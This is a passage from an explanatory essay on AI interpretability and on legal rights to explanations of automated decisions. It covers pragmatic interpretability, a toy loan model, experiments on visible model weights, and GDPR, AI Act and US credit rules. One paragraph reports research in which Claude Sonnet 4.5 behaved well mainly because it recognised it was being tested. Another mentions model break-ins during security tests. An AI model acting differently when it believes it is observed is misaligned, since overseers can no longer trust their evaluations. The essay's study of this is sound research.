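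That standard is harder to meet than it sounds. If the prompt mentions the Titanic and the Titanic neuron is active, the neuron's label adds no information beyond what is already in the prompt. The preeclampsia features in Claude 3.5 Haiku met the standard because the prompt never named the condition and suppressing the features changed the model's answer.

Labels can also look right when a network has learned nothing. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) collect cases in which feature attribution, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. They propose testing every finding against a clear alternative, such as the possibility that an untrained network would give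 the same result.

### Why two laboratories gave up on complete accounts

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks before Cammarata's essay appeared. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) say the team now chooses problems that matter for safety and measures progress on concrete tasks.

Much of their reasoning comes from a year of work on sparse autoencoders. They had measured progress by how accurately the features reconstructed a model's activations, but could not say what a better score meant. They learned more from practical tests, some of which went badly. For example, they had expected classifiers built on these features to perform better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not.

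Nanda's main example of the new approach in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to zero in Anthropic's usual tests, but this was because it had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. This simple technique required one direction rather than a map of the network, and Nanda stresses that it worked better than more complex ones.

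Nanda and colleagues don't rule out a complete account, given enough time, but in an interview introduced by Robert Wiblin, Nanda said the most ambitious version of the project is probably dead.

Anthropic announced a similar change on 3 December 2026, two months after Cammarata's essay. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now focuses on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who read only the text will miss more. Another is that the team has to investigate incidents such as the break-ins during security tests. These investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted in a particular case, so the change has increased Anthropic's need for explanations of individual outputs.

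Gao defends the original aim. He compares trying one fix after another on a misbehaving model to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, and understanding the mechanism to using a proper debugger, which can reveal several false assumptions at once. Someone who knows why a safety method works also has a better chance of knowing when it will stop working. He admits that every existing technique scores zero by the strictest measures available, but he sees this as a reason to keep working on these techniques.

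A reader replied that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that answering even one question with certainty would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer. The reader also mentioned self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate when a researcher removes one part. These objections seem stronger against guarantees than against Gao's more modest next step, a readable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model.

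### What an explanation of one output would still need

Suppose that every neuron had a correct label. If $d_t$ is the direction in the residual stream that raises the score of token $t$, a neuron's direct contribution to that score is roughly

$$c_j(x) = a_j(x)\,(w_j \cdot d_t)$$

The part in brackets is the same for every prompt, so a label can describe it. The activation $a_j(x)$ changes with the prompt, as the activations in the two-unit network changed with the input. The label "adds John" is correct for both the prompt about passwords and the one about the Gospel, but to explain either answer, someone has to find out what activated the neuron on that prompt.

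Knowing which neurons were active isn't enough to explain a prediction either. The six neurons for "an" usually have a large effect, but removing them changes almost nothing on prompts such as "to give you an", where the next word is "example". The phrase is so common that the model presumably has other ways to complete it. The neurons and their function are the same on these prompts as on others, so no label could reveal the difference, and someone has to remove the neurons on that prompt and measure the effect.

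Even then, the answer depends on how the researcher tests the neurons. Removing any one of the six does almost no damage, but removing several disrupts the prediction. A researcher who removed them only one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered.

Research on readable neurons still relies on methods for explaining individual predictions. Shilov and colleagues score neurons by gradient times input, and Arora and colleagues also use gradients to find the neurons behind an answer. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) traces how a small, readable model predicted "eat" for a hungry character who had gone looking for something to do. Some neurons responded to the words "for", "something" and "to", others represented hunger, and later ones promoted "eat". Forcing a hunger neuron to a strongly negative value made "eat" much less likely and words such as "spin" more likely. The neurons' labels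 make this account easy to follow, but they would not have shown on their own which neurons to include.

Readable MLP neurons would also not explain attention. For example, they would not have shown why Claude 3.5 Haiku chose option B in a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended.

Readable neurons would still improve explanations. Researchers could build an attribution graph from the model's own neurons instead of a transcoder's features, so the graph would not need error nodes like those that hid why Haiku refused the request with scrambled spelling. A shared catalogue of neurons would also save much of the work of interpreting each graph.

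Labelling features in advance would make it harder to tailor an explanation to the answer. At present, researchers often name a feature while studying the prompt they want to explain, and they may choose a name that fits the explanation they expect. If a catalogue had already listed Haiku's last-digit feature under addition, after tests on thousands of other texts, anyone who found it active in the *Polymer* citation would have had to look for a sum there.

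## Who needs which kind of account?

Developers repair models and auditors certify them. Professionals such as loan officers decide whether to rely on an output, and the people affected may want to contest it. An account that helps with one of these tasks can be useless for another. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) point out in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* that what suits a regulator asking why a lender turned one person down may not suit a data scientist debugging the model.

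### One refused loan, four accounts

Suppose a lender scores applicants with the two-unit network. Let $x_1$ be the years an applicant has spent in their current job and $x_2$ their savings in thousands of pounds. The score is

$$y = 5\max(0,\, x_1 - 2) + \max(0,\, x_2)$$

and the lender accepts anyone who scores 8 or more. An applicant with one year in the job and £3,000 in savings scores 3, so the lender refuses the loan.

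Besold and Uckelman (2018) discuss a refusal like this in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*. Telling the applicant that the algorithm's output was "no" gives a reason, but it explains no more than telling a child who wants a second piece of candy "because I said so." In their view, an explanation has to be relevant to the purpose of the question and leave the person better able to act. By that standard, each of the four people needs a different account.

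| Person | Account | Part that comes from inspection | Part that comes from this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model gives no points for a job shorter than two years, so it treats one month and 23 months alike. | The threshold and the weights | An example to test a repair on |
| Auditor | More savings or a longer time in the job can never lower a score. Postcode is not an input. | The signs of the weights and the list of inputs | Almost nothing |
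| Loan officer | All 3 points came from savings. The applicant changed employers last year after twelve years in the same trade, which the model doesn't take into account. | What the model leaves out | The points and the job history |
| Applicant | You got no points for one year in your job and 3 for your savings. Three years in the job, or savings of £8,000, would have been enough. | The threshold and the pass mark | The data, the points and the changes that would have reversed the decision |

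The developer and the auditor both need more than the weights. The two-year threshold is a fault only if people with shorter jobs repay their loans better than the model assumes, and the developer needs repayment records to find that out. The auditor may worry that young people tend to have shorter jobs, so that the model puts them at a disadvantage without using their age. The weights don't show who has short jobs, so the auditor needs data on many applicants.

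The applicant's account can reveal an error that inspecting the model would miss. Suppose the lender's records show one year in the job, but the applicant has been there for four. The correct score is 13, well above the pass mark. The model has no fault for a developer to repair, and an auditor would rightly approve it, but an applicant who reads "one year in your job" can see the mistake immediately.

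In a large network, the entries in the third column of the table would be much harder to find. The lender could still alter the applicant's data and rerun the model to find out what would have changed the decision.

### Do people decide better when they can see the weights?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated New York apartment prices with help from a model. The model was a linear regression, not a neural network. Its simplest version added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracted $260,000.

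The first experiment divided 1,250 participants into five groups. Four groups had a model that used either two or eight features of each apartment, with its weights either shown or hidden. The fifth group had no model. All the participants could see all eight features, and the researchers chose apartments for which the two models' rounded predictions were nearly always the same, so only the presentation differed. For each of twelve apartments, participants with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price.

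The last two apartments were trick cases with more bathrooms than bedrooms. One had one bedroom and two bathrooms, and the model valued it at $1.19 million, though it had sold for $649,000. The other, which the researchers invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model valued it at about $1.5 million.

The table gives the main results. The value *p* is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the presentation had no effect.

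| Experiment | Predicting the model | Following it on ordinary apartments | Correcting it on the three-bathroom apartment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: New York prices, 1,250 people | Best with two features and visible weights (*p* < 0.001) | No clear difference (*p* = 0.5) | Worse with visible weights (*p* = 0.003) |
| 2: prices cut to a tenth, 750 people | Same result (*p* < 0.001) | No clear difference (*p* = 0.63) | Worse with visible weights (*p* < 0.001) |
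| 3: own estimates first, 1,000 people | Not tested | No clear difference (*p* = 0.38) | No clear difference (*p* = 0.85) |
| 4: some people warned about odd layouts, 800 people | Not tested | Not tested | Worse with visible weights if not warned (*p* < 0.001), no difference if warned (*p* = 0.996) |

The second column of results compares the simplest presentation, two features with visible weights, with the most opaque, eight features without them.

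Seeing the weights of the two-feature model helped people predict its output, but it didn't make them follow the model more closely when they should have. On ordinary apartments, participants would have done better by accepting the model's estimate. On the real apartment with two bathrooms, people without a model made better estimates than people with one.

Seeing the weights did modest harm. The published statistics for the first experiment imply that people who saw them stayed about $37,000 closer to the mistaken $1.5 million than people who didn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the strange layout. The third and fourth experiments fit this idea, because people who had already priced the apartment themselves, or had read a warning about it, did equally well with and without the weights. But the warning directed people to the problem,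 so it might have closed the gap even if distraction wasn't the cause.

The researchers had used the same weights to design a test case that the model would misprice. They could see that the model would add $350,000 for every extra bathroom, even in a one-bedroom apartment. The weights therefore helped the researchers find a general fault but hindered the people judging a particular case.

The display also showed exactly how the linear model's weights and the apartment's features produced the price, so a false explanation can't be the reason people did worse. The participants were lay people, though, and a loan officer who uses the same model every day might learn to ignore the numbers that don't matter. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest asking professionals for their own estimate first, flagging unusual cases, and hiding the weights until someone asks for them.

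Concept relevance propagation helped people recognise when a black border had affected a neural network's prediction. But their task was to judge the network, and understanding why a model gave an answer doesn't necessarily make someone better at deciding whether the answer is right.

### The European right to an explanation

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, protects people from fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

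Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that calculating a credit score counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The EU's Court of Justice ruled this way in 2023 in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, rejecting the argument that the agency only calculates a score and the lender makes the decision.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU explained what the person must be told. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found CK's credit insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet later gave CK information that indicated very good credit. It also told CK that certain social and demographic data had been weighted equally, which didn't explain the refusal.

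An Austrian court ruled that this wasn't enough, but the authorities in Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. When CK appealed, a second court asked an expert what the agency should disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after, so CK could check the answer.

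The Court of Justice, by contrast, held that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement. The person must be able to understand which of their data the system used, and the company can't refuse to explain on the grounds that the system is too complicated. The Court suggested that telling the person how far different data would have led to a different result could be enough.

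For the refused loan, the applicant's row of the table would probably be enough. The network's formula probably wouldn't be, even though it is short and completely accurate, because most applicants couldn't work out from it what had counted against them. A list of attribution scores might not be enough either. A score's sign doesn't reliably show how the output responds to a change in the data, so the lender should run the model again with different data.

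Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The CJEU held that a company that makes this objection must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see. National law can't automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved.

### A new right with nothing to apply to yet

Many lenders leave the final decision to a person, so it might not be based solely on automated processing. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some of these decisions. It lets people ask the organisation using a high-risk system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the current text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental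 rights. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

The AI Act classifies systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes. Most of the Act, including the right in Article 86, applies from 2 August 2026, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). But under the amendments, published in July 2026, the rules that classify systems such as credit scoring as high-risk now apply only from 2 December 2027. A Council of the EU working document on the proposed delay acknowledges that no system counts as high-risk until those rules apply. Article 86 is therefore formally in force, but applicants probably can't use it before December 2027.

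Some may not be able to use it even then. If a high-risk system is already on the market by that date, the Act will apply to it only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) adds that a company can keep selling units of the same type and model if the design stays the same. In Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, the German MEP Sergey Lagodinsky calls this a loophole. A lender that keeps an old scoring model unchanged might never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86, though it could still owe one under the GDPR.

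### Specific reasons in the United States

American lenders have had to explain refusals for much longer. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 entitles a refused applicant to the specific reasons, even when a complex model made the decision. Because the duty is in the statute, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the detailed rules, can't abolish it.

Under those rules, known as Regulation B, a lender must give the principal reasons, and it isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, but the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The applicant in the example might be told only "length of employment", without learning that three years would have been enough.

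The commentary also lets lenders choose the principal reasons in different ways. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. Suppose an applicant has 0 points for their job and 3 for their savings. If people who only just passed averaged 6 and 2, the applicant falls short only on the job, so the job is the reason. If all applicants averaged 4 and 9, the applicant is 4 points short on the job and 6 short on savings, so savings come first. Both answers are accurate, but they depend on the baseline, as Shapley values do.

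### Must the reasons be the real ones?

A justification that merely supports the refusal would not satisfy the GDPR or the American rules. If the lender blamed the applicant's debts, which the model doesn't use, it would not be describing the principles "actually applied" or the factors actually scored. Both standards are stricter than the one Besold and Uckelman propose, under which a practical explanation need only approximate the truth. But neither requires a complete account. Lawmakers and judges seem to want something true and short, much as Doran and colleagues accept that a doctor may simplify a diagnosis for a patient.

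Article 86 is less clear, because the "main elements of the decision" could mean the factors behind the score or the reasons a loan officer wrote down afterwards. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. People could not do so if the officer had invented the reasons.

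An authority can sometimes spot a false explanation without examining the model. In CK's case, the information indicated good credit, but the phone company had refused the contract for bad credit, so something was missing from the explanation. The Court held that the agency had to explain any such difference between the result it reported and the one it used.

When an explanation is consistent with the result, the authority can test it by running the model again. If the lender blames the applicant's time in the job, the test supports the explanation, because changing one year to three reverses the decision. An explanation based on debts fails, since changing them has no effect. The authority should also change data that the lender didn't mention. If a different postcode reverses the decision, the explanation left out something important. These tests require the version of the model that made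 the decision and the data it received, so the lender has to keep both. Under the GDPR, data protection authorities can already demand the information they need for their work.

An explanation can pass such tests and still hide the part of the model that the applicant might most want to challenge. For example, the lender could truthfully tell the applicant that savings of £8,000 would have been enough and never mention the two-year threshold. To find the threshold, the authority would have to try many different values or inspect the network. The expert's list of other people's scores could also help, because it would show that people with one month and 23 months in their jobs get the same points.

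Rerunning the model can't show whether a loan officer's written reasons are the real ones, because the officer isn't part of the model. The authority would have to compare many of the officer's decisions with the scores. If the officer almost never departs from the score, the written reasons probably had little to do with the refusal, and the applicant needs an explanation of the score.
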